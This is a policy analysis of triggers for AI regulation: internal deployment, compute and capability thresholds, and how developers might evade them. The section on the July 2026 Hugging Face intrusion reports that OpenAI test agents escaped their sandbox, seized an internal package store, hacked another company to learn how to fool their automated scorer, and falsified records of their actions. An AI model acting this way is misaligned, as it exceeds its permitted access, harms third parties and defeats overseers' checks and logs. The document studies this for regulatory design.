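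The notice period should be long enough for an outside team to repeat the main tests, perhaps 60 days. Developers would owe no notice for models below the threshold, which include nearly all those published today. If legislators never update the date, the law will eventually block models that are no more dangerous than those on millions of laptops. If they update it every year, the law will permit the same gradual increase as DeepSeek's tiers.

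## Covering models used only inside the developer

Rules on apps, APIs and open weights don't cover what a developer does with a model before releasing it, or with a model it never releases. For GPT-4, the period before release lasted six months, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

Rules based on distribution don't cover models used only inside the developer, and this gap grows as developers use AI to do AI research. In 2025 OpenAI said it hoped to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Selling access to such a model would also speed up competitors' research, so the developer has a commercial reason to keep it in-house, and the strongest models could be held back the longest.

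### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. Only a few staff used this model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with difficult tasks and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers commercially, played a smaller part. Both models ran without the safeguards that customers get, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability.

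- **May:** During training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. Some also used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking tests. On-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests two days later.
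- **8–13 July:** Agents reached the internet again, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and broke into the company's main systems from 11 July.
- **16–21 July:** Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it announced their role on 21 July.

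The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, but that agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

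Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers working for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had an impossible task. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

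OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, nobody told the agents to attack another company, so a rule against malicious users would not have prevented the attack.

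OpenAI shut down the research model and related versions, then tightened its network restrictions and isolated risky code more strictly. It also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though the company designed the system knowing what had happened.

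The paper also reports that in preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by more than 99 percent when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. Customers were therefore getting a much safer version than the one running inside the company.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across major developers, including lesser failures such as faking results. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI's investigation supports their view, because it found that training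 had rewarded some agents for getting round the limits of their tasks.

### What counts as placing on the market

Most of a provider's duties under the EU AI Act start when it places a model on the market. This has to happen in the course of a commercial activity, but nobody has to pay. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list the routes that qualify, which the law firm Freshfields summarises:

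- an API, a cloud service, a web chatbot or a mobile app
- a software library or a public repository
- a physical copy, or a copy on a customer's own machines
- some internal processes

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model used only in internal processes still counts as placed on the market if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect people's rights in the Union. This follows Recital 97 of the Act, which exempts a company's own model only when its use is purely internal and meets neither condition. A bank that trains a model to decide who gets a loan has therefore placed it on the market, even if no customer uses the model. The bank probably has not done so if its staff only use the model to summarise meetings.

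A research model is harder to classify. If it writes most of the code for a developer's next commercial model, the developer could still argue that human engineers would have written that code without it, only more slowly. Whether the research model is "essential" then depends on how much longer they would have taken. The law firm Weil's guide, *Are you a GPAI model provider*, concludes that the Act generally doesn't apply to internal use unless one of the two conditions is met.

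Pistillo makes the case for wider coverage:

1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the Union, which includes supplying it "for own use".
2. To do useful work inside a company, a model usually needs tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system.
3. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

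On this reading, a developer could place a model on the market just by giving it to its own staff in Europe. The third step in the argument is the weakest, because a recital can help interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The Act also excludes models still in research or development, which counts against this reading. Pistillo accepts that the question is still open.

Even if this argument succeeds, two exceptions could exclude much of a laboratory's work. One covers models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo compares it with the exemption in EU chemicals law, which favours small-scale work under controlled conditions over product development. The exception would probably cover training a small model to study deception, but not using a model to improve the training of the next commercial one.

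The other exception covers research and testing before a system enters service. OpenAI's hacking tests look very much like such testing, so Pistillo's argument might cover the research model when staff used it in Europe for ordinary work, but not when it attacked Hugging Face.

If a developer later sells a model, some EU duties can apply to the period before the sale. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run. The code of practice requires risk assessment throughout that lifecycle. However, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found that the guidelines do not significantly explain what providers must do before release. If a developer never sells the model, it may not count as a provider, in which case it would not owe these duties.

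OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office about the intrusion. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That duty is easier to apply here because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If only the research model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident to the AI Office.

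The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. It can now demand documents and corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. 张颖 (2026) reports in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that in late August the Commission confirmed sending information requests to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She considers the exclusion of unreleased models a structural flaw and expects legislators to create a category of "quasi-providers" with duties during training and testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts what they keep in-house. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the Act covers unreleased models.

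### State laws on internal use

California's SB 53 covers internal use directly. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally and how they review safeguards before extensive internal use. They must also send the state regular risk summaries.

It isn't clear that the Hugging Face intrusion would have triggered the act's duty to report incidents. The conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the intrusion killed nobody and there is no sign that it caused a billion dollars in damage. The clause on models that deceive their developer comes closer to applying, because agents altered some records of their own actions in tests that were not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, not just the automated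 scorer, and the clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The word "extensively" leaves another gap. Few of OpenAI's staff used the research model, so a company could argue that such use was not extensive, even with hundreds of agents running at once. A better measure would be how many copies are running and what they have permission to do.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's wording, so its duties on internal use should be largely the same. According to 张颖, Illinois lists development among the activities its act regulates, although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. She describes internal risk assessments and annual outside audits as indirect ways to control what happens before deployment. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so Illinois may get better evidence about whether developers follow their own policies. All three acts apply only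 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has said only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The federal framework does little more to cover models used only inside the developer. Even if its limits on employee access apply to the developer's own staff, they last only for the review before release.

State officials can also use ordinary investigations. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve documents. But they could do this only because the company and its victim had disclosed the intrusion.

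### Choosing the event that starts the duty

The July case is a useful check on a proposed trigger, because a rule that applied only after the testing stage would have come too late.

| Event | When it would have applied to the research model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Before the May warnings | Nobody knows yet what the model can do |
| First use of tools, including in training | By May at the latest | Developers train and test many versions |
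| End of training | Perhaps only after the intrusion, as OpenAI stopped related training on 25 July | A developer can always train a model further |
| First use by staff | When researchers began working with it | Agents can cause harm in automated tests before that |
| Use in AI research | When researchers began using it in their work | Research on a model is hard to separate from research by it |

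Different duties should begin at different times. The start of a large training run is a good time for a short notice, since the developer already knows how much compute it plans to use. Containment and monitoring should begin when the model can first run code or use other tools. A full risk assessment can wait until staff want to use the model for work other than testing, such as AI research. The developer should repeat the assessment before giving the model wider permissions.

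A regulator would learn about most models from the training notice, and cloud companies could confirm the largest training runs. Incidents are harder to discover. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report that week under a duty to report known incidents. Developers would first need to be required to monitor their models. Victims and the developer's employees also need a safe way to contact the regulator.

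The reporting duty has to exclude trivial events. Suppose a company runs a million tests a month and agents probe their surroundings in one test per thousand. Reporting each attempt would produce 1,000 notices a month, and a serious one could easily go unread. Reporting only successful escapes would be more manageable. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had an escape to report in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

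A law could set out these duties as follows:

> A developer must contain and monitor a covered model from when the model can first use software tools, including during training and testing. The developer must send the regulator a risk assessment before staff use the model for any purpose other than testing it, and before giving the model wider permissions. The developer must notify the regulator within [number] hours of learning that the model has gained access to a system outside its assigned environment, even if nobody was harmed. These duties apply whether or not the developer intends to release the model.

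### Trade secrets, slower research and weak visibility

Developers can fairly object that reports on unreleased models could reveal valuable methods. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. They paraphrased other passages and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. A regulator could similarly read sensitive records at the developer's offices and publish a summary, so that it would hold fewer secrets that could be stolen.

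The effect on research speed depends mostly on whether the developer must wait for permission. Requiring approval for every experiment would cause long delays, because developers constantly produce new versions of their models. The wording above requires notices and assessments but no approval, and it allows tests without safeguards. A developer that follows the rule might still fall slightly behind a foreign competitor that doesn't. But accidents also delay research. OpenAI, for example, had to stop work on the research model and its derivatives, and postponed the release of Astra.

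The hardest problem is that a regulator can see little of how these models are used. It would depend on the developer's records, and AI agents have tampered with some of those records. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified actions, though all the cases they saw were minor. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs that its monitors ultimately use, but an outsider could check that only with access to the original logs.

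Evaluators working inside the laboratory could get that access. The METR and Redwood investigation shows how useful this can be, since it corrected the common belief that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. The researchers had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. However, OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the May incidents and the company's own investigation, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The researchers also acknowledged considering whether their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again.

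A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because developers also decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and nobody makes them disclose those decisions. Evaluators with a right to see those decisions could ask OpenAI why its staff let the tests continue after the alert on 27 June.

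## Checking how each trigger can be evaded

A developer can avoid the duties described so far by building the model differently, counting or testing it differently, or changing how it reaches users. How much a drafter should worry about each method depends on what it costs, how much capability the developer gives up, how likely anyone is to notice, and whether the regulator can repair the rule. The most worrying methods are cheap and hard to detect, and they don't reduce the model's capability.

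Many of these methods also have ordinary engineering uses. Companies distil models and spread training across data centres to save money or electricity, so using a technique doesn't prove that a company wants to avoid a law.

### Distillation from a model that never reaches the market

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that trains a "teacher" model above a compute threshold, never markets it, and sells a smaller student trained on its outputs. They estimate that the student could need up to ten times less compute than a comparable model trained from scratch. In one set of experiments, the saving was 60 percent. Most of the evidence comes from small, older models, and they acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure savings.

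The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have since settled how to count compute for such a student. A provider must count the compute it uses to generate private training data, including for answers it discards, but need not count the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^25 operations. It then generates a trillion tokens of training data, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^24 operations. A student model with 50 billion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, including those, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. The student's official total, including the data generation, is 7 × 10^24. This is below the EU threshold, although the whole project took more than seven times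 as many operations.

The company would escape only the presumption of systemic risk. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that the Commission could still classify a strong student model by its capabilities, though it would have to notice the model first. The Commission could perhaps also argue that the teacher model is on the market because it is used in an internal process essential to a commercial product.

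In California, a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for a student model trained with fewer operations than that.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. A law could cover every distilled model whose teacher model is above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for all distilled models. The first is better targeted, because the second would cover many weak models distilled from weak teachers. But the first works only if developers must tell the regulator which models generated their training data.

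### Building on an existing model

A company can also reduce training compute by starting from weights that someone has already trained. In model expansion, it adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and then trains the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. With a saving of 60 percent, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^25 operations to train takes 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

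The Commission tells providers to count the compute used to produce any weights they start from. This stops a company from leaving out the compute of a large model it builds on, but it does little about expansion, in which a small model is grown into a larger one. In one experiment, the small starting model accounted for only 1 percent of the total compute.

When a different company modifies a model, the Commission applies the one-third rule described earlier, which compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, though its technical documentation need cover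 only its own changes.

The European Commission set the limit high so that most companies can fine-tune models without new duties. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may reach the limit today. The rule is not binding, but it shows how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower figure for a related question, when fine-tuning should count toward an American threshold. They assume that a model's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute, and look for the smallest increase that would clearly improve the model. They take that to be a 2 percent fall in loss:

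0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Compute has to rise by about 14.4 percent, which the proposed limit rounds up to 15. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that limit would be 4.5 × 10^24, compared with 10^25 under the one-third rule. Neither limit would cover someone who removes a model's safeguards using little compute. A rule for that kind of change has to depend on what the modifier did, such as publishing a version without safeguards, rather than on how much compute it took.

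The one-third rule could also miss a chain of modifiers. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute used to train the model they received, the final version will have used about 2.2 times the original compute, but no company will have crossed the limit. Applying the limit to the total of all changes since the last provider would prevent this.

Some improvements need no training. Harned describes researchers who connected six openly available models so that each received the others' answers. The combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. A compute threshold for single models would miss this improvement because connecting the models adds no training compute, so a regulator would have to test the combined product.

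### Spending more compute on each answer

A developer can train a smaller model and let it work longer on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, even more inference compute can replace a thousandfold increase or more.

They propose adding the equivalent amount to the training total. A model trained with 10^24 operations that spends a thousand times the usual compute on each request would then count as a 10^26 model. But the compute spent on each request isn't a fixed property of the model. A provider can change it overnight, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose their own level.

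Cost gives some protection, because a company with millions of users can't easily afford to pay a thousand times more for each request. But an attacker who needs one good answer might pay that much, and so might a laboratory using the model for its own research.

Ansari finds that the compute-threshold regimes he surveys do not cover inference. He rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but he considers none adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to hide what it does. For ordinary companies, the capability test suggested earlier, with a realistic attacker's budget, is a simpler fix than converting between training and inference compute.

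### Splitting a training run

Ball predicted in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that developers could split a training run among data centres so that no single site used enough computing to report. He argued that when a law makes cloud companies identify only their largest customers, everyone else can learn from it how small to keep each piece.

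Where training happens doesn't change a model's total compute under the EU or California thresholds, but splitting a run across data centres hides the evidence of that total. Splitting matters more under rules aimed at data centres, such as President Biden's 2023 order, which set reporting duties for powerful computing clusters. Harned notes that the order measured single data centres, while the vetoed SB 1047 dropped that condition.

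The company loses no capability but has to keep distant chips synchronised, which takes difficult engineering and fast connections. Large developers have reason to solve that problem anyway, because there may be no single site with enough electricity.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Researchers haven't systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a run is spread across several providers. The natural fix for split runs is for cloud companies to report chip-hours by ultimate owner to one body that adds them up, which would also catch runs divided among subsidiaries. Developers' own data centres would not be covered and need inspection.

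### Reporting too little

The simplest way to evade a compute threshold is to report a lower number. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the former American regime had no independent technical way to verify a developer's figure. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models showed that outside estimates are a poor substitute.

The Commission accepts a compute estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission could fix this by requiring notice whenever the threshold lies within the margin of error.

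A company that tells a larger lie risks a heavy fine, and its engineers would probably know about the lie. Investigators can compare the reported compute with cloud bills and electricity use. Chips that securely count their own operations would give better evidence, but Ansari cites estimates that they are 18 months to four years from completion and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into use. No regulator has publicly accused a developer of under-reporting compute to escape a threshold.

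### Does using less compute make a model safer?

Heim and Koessler claim that cutting compute to escape a threshold also makes the model less dangerous. This is right if the developer uses the same methods and only trains less. Under the relationship between compute and loss that Pistillo and Villalobos assume, halving the compute raises loss by about 11 percent.

A developer just above the compute threshold can avoid the rule and still train nearly the same model. Cutting a training run from 1.2 × 10^25 to just under 10^25 FLOP raises loss by less than 3 percent and presumably reduces risk only slightly.

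The claim is weakest for the methods a well-advised company would choose. Distillation and expansion reduce the counted compute while keeping most of the capability, and extra inference can restore capability lost by using a smaller training run. Splitting and under-reporting don't reduce the compute used. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations show how capable a model can be below a threshold, although there is no sign that Anthropic designed them to avoid one.

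A company that trains its own teacher model for distillation still has high total spending on compute, even when the student's compute count is low. An entity trigger based on research spending would therefore still cover that company, but not one that distilled a competitor's model.

### Weak tests and scores just below the line

A developer can avoid a capability threshold by testing its model badly. It might allow the model too few attempts, leave out useful tools or hire evaluators who don't know the field. This takes almost no effort and doesn't reduce the model's real ability, and outsiders will rarely notice unless they can run the test themselves.

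Even an honest test leaves room for selection. Suppose a model's true ability is slightly above the threshold, but chance gives it a 25 percent probability of scoring below on any one run. A company that runs the test four times and reports only the lowest score will appear to be under the line with probability:

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68 percent

A duty to register tests in advance and submit every result would stop this. So would having the regulator choose which outside team repeats the test.

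A developer could also keep a model just below the capability threshold. If it does so by making the model worse at planning attacks, the rule has worked. Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger here than for compute, because avoiding a well-designed capability threshold means giving up the dangerous ability. The exception is a model that has learned to do badly only on the test. A developer might also release a weak version and strengthen it a month later, which is another reason to require new tests after updates.

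The EU's procedure already discourages some of these tactics. A provider that contests its classification must keep complying while the Commission considers its arguments, so a weak objection doesn't delay its obligations. If the provider wins, it must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially or turn out to have been misleading. The EU's relative standard also gives companies no fixed score to stay below, though this makes it harder for honest companies to know whether their models meet the standard.

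More precise criteria may take a while. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 but ranked the systemic-risk criteria lower.

Developers might deliberately test their models weakly to escape a legal threshold, but so far this is only a prediction. It would be hard to observe because the EU has not set a threshold score and the United States keeps its score secret.

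### Calling a public service a business service

A company could evade a rule for public services by requiring a "business account" but giving one to anybody who ticks a box. The model and its users would stay the same. An official can discover this by signing up, and the definition of a public service suggested earlier for China's rule would close the loophole.

This too is a prediction, though ChatGPT's classification under the EU's Digital Services Act shows why companies already have reason to care about labels.

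### False accounts and the distillation campaigns

Evasion through resellers and false accounts is well documented, as in the cases of the chikungunya researchers and the Chinese dating apps. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has alleged were attempts to copy the model's abilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours.

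The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. They also mixed this traffic with ordinary requests. Anthropic traced them through shared internet addresses, payment patterns and other data, so providers have to look for patterns across accounts, as with espionage. Identity checks would make evasion harder, but proxy services that resell access can present themselves as legitimate customers.

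In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The officials have a point, since Anthropic itself says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. But the dispute is over copying a competitor's model without permission, and the strongest part of the American complaint is the use of false accounts. The accusers also have a commercial or strategic interest in the dispute.

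It is much less certain how much ability the campaigns transferred. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would supply 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. DeepSeek's share would be only 300 million tokens. But even a few worked solutions from a stronger model can be very valuable late in training, when a model is learning to reason or use tools. One US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

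DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish open weights, so an ability that Anthropic offers only through hosted access could reappear, at least in part, in a model that anyone can download. Vetting Anthropic's customers would not help after that. A capability threshold could cover that model however it acquired the ability, provided that the country where its developer publishes it has such a rule.

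### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Blocking a service in one country leaves it running everywhere else, as happened when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used Italy's sudden ban as a natural experiment. To measure evasion, they collected daily data from EU countries on use of the anonymity network Tor and on Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be abroad. They combined data from the other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban.

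On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 points above that estimate, on an index scaled to each country's own searches, and over the working week they averaged 20.6 points above it. Use of Tor bridges, entry points that are harder to block, rose 9 to 10 percent, while use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. These figures show that many people looked for a way round the ban, but they don't measure how many reached ChatGPT.

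The same study compared more than 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the ban and the four after it. It found no significant overall effect on how much code Italians produced. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive, while experienced ones resolved fewer reported problems.

Other estimates differ. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied about 8,000 users and found that those with a listed employer or other organisation were about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two working days. The 2024 paper replaces this first version. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an 8.7 percent fall in productivity in the first week and found more searches for VPNs.

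None of this isolates how well the block worked. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and many employers prohibit VPNs on work computers. So a programmer whose output stayed the same might have evaded the ban, switched tools or never needed ChatGPT.

A ban can put pressure on a provider even when some people evade it. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and ChatGPT returned in late April. A privacy rule can succeed even if a few thousand people get round it for a month, but that much evasion could defeat a rule meant to keep a model from one skilled attacker, who could get a VPN in minutes.

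### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The DeepSeek removals of 2025 are an example of a regulator blocking an app while the underlying model's weights are public. The app disappeared from Italian app stores in late January, and on 30 January the data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

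In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February at the privacy regulator's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The app returned to stores in late April.

Throughout both episodes, anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, and American cloud companies offered it on their own servers. This did little to undermine the regulators' privacy goal, because a person who runs R1 at home sends no data to DeepSeek. If the regulators had instead acted because R1 could help someone build a weapon, removing the app would have achieved almost nothing.

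Authorities can partly counter evasion from abroad by acting against businesses within their reach, such as app stores and payment companies. The EU also tries to ensure that some company is always responsible. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

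### Publishing weights to avoid review

The American framework excludes open models, so a company could avoid government review by publishing a model's weights. It would lose much of its income from the model and all control over the copies, so few companies would do this just to avoid a 30-day review. However, a developer that already planned an open release would have one more reason to go ahead.

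If a company published a model's weights to gain the exemption for open models, everyone would notice, but only after it was too late to withdraw the model. Of all the evasion methods, this one could increase the danger most, because the rule would give the company a reason to choose the channel with the least control. Ending the exemption for open models above a capability threshold, as the EU does for models with systemic risk, would fix this. No developer is known to have published weights to gain an exemption.

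### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost to whoever uses it | Capability given up | Likely to be noticed? | Main repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling an unreleased teacher | Training two models | Little | No, unless developers must name teachers | Cover students of covered models | Technique common, evasion predicted |
| Building on an existing model | Low | Little | Sometimes | Add up changes and test the result | Technique common, evasion predicted |
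| More inference compute | High for each answer | Little | Not from training records | Test with large budgets | Technique common, evasion predicted |
| Splitting a training run | Difficult engineering | None | Not by one cloud company | Combine records by owner | Evasion predicted |
| Under-reporting compute | Risk of fines | None | Only through audits or insiders | Check bills and power use | Predicted |
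| Weak capability tests | Almost none | None | Only if outsiders test too | Independent tests, all results reported | Predicted |
| Release just below the line | Some lost performance | Some, if the test is sound | Yes, with repeat tests | Safety margin and new tests after updates | Predicted |
| Relabelling a public service | Almost none | None | Yes | Define "public" by who can join | Predicted |
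| Resellers and false accounts | Low | None | Often late | Monitor patterns across accounts | Observed |
| Using a service hosted abroad | Low | None | Yes for services, rarely for users | Act through app stores and local companies | Observed |
| Publishing weights to avoid review | Lost sales and control | None | Yes, but too late | End the exemption for dangerous models | Predicted |

Channel triggers aren't necessarily the easiest to evade, even though all the observed cases involve them. Providers can detect false accounts and researchers can count searches for VPNs, but a misleading compute report or a lax capability test may never be discovered. Channel rules are also older and more numerous, so people have had more opportunities to evade them.

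The triggers also differ in who can evade them. Users and outside companies can get round a limit on hosted access even when the provider obeys it. Evading a compute or capability threshold usually takes a decision by the developer, a large company that regulators can find and whose hundreds of employees might report it. This makes the thresholds easier to enforce once the regulator has a right to inspect records and repeat tests.

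Drafters can't foresee every method. Tax laws in many countries deal with this through a general rule against arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could use the same idea, but purpose is hard to prove when distillation also saves money. Wording based on the result would be easier to apply:

> The regulator may treat a model as covered if its tested abilities are similar to those of a covered model, however the developer trained, counted or distributed it. The developer must disclose any other model whose weights or outputs contributed substantially to the model's training. The regulator must give reasons for its decision, and the developer may contest it but must comply in the meantime.

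## Testing the triggers on six cases and combining them

Drafters can find many of a trigger's mistakes before a law passes by applying it to a few specific models. Four of the cases below are real and two are invented:

- The research model that did most of the work when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI never intended to release it.
- Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners.
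- Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, which anyone can use through Anthropic's servers.
- Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, which largely matched Fable 5.
- A small distilled model that a start-up publishes for download. It has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, some of them written by a stronger model, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations.
- A companion app with two million users. It runs on another company's hosted model, which took about 10^24 operations to train.

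Two of the six triggers are compute thresholds, one of which also includes California's revenue floor of $500 million. Another is a capability test that resembles the American framework but is compulsory. It measures hacking ability shortly before a closed model's release and exempts open models. The other three triggers are offering a service to the public, publishing weights and letting staff use a model for real work.

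| Case | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and revenue floor | Capability test, closed models only | Service offered to the public | Publication of weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | Unknown: compute undisclosed | Unknown: compute undisclosed | Missed: no release, so no test | Missed: no outside users | Missed: never published | Caught: staff used it |
| Mythos 5 | Unknown: compute undisclosed | Unknown: compute undisclosed | Caught: strong at hacking | Missed: only approved partners can join | Missed: hosted only | Caught: staff use it |
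| Fable 5 | Unknown: compute undisclosed | Unknown: compute undisclosed | Caught: same model as Mythos 5 | Caught: anyone can sign up | Missed: hosted only | Caught: staff use it |
| Kimi K3 | Unknown: weights don't reveal total compute | Unknown: weights don't reveal total compute | Missed: open models are exempt | Caught only where a company hosts it | Caught: anyone can download it | Unknown: depends on what Moonshot's staff do with it |
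| Small distilled model | Missed: far below | Missed: far below | Missed: open models are exempt | Missed: download only | Caught: anyone can download it | Missed: built for others to use |
| Companion app | Missed: far below | Missed: far below | Missed: weak at hacking | Caught: anyone can join | Missed: hosted only | Missed: built for customers |

### Where compute is unknown

Undisclosed compute accounts for eight of the nine unknowns. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published compute figures for its models in the table. Anyone can count the parameters in Kimi K3's file, but the file doesn't show how many tokens Moonshot trained the model on or how much reinforcement learning followed.

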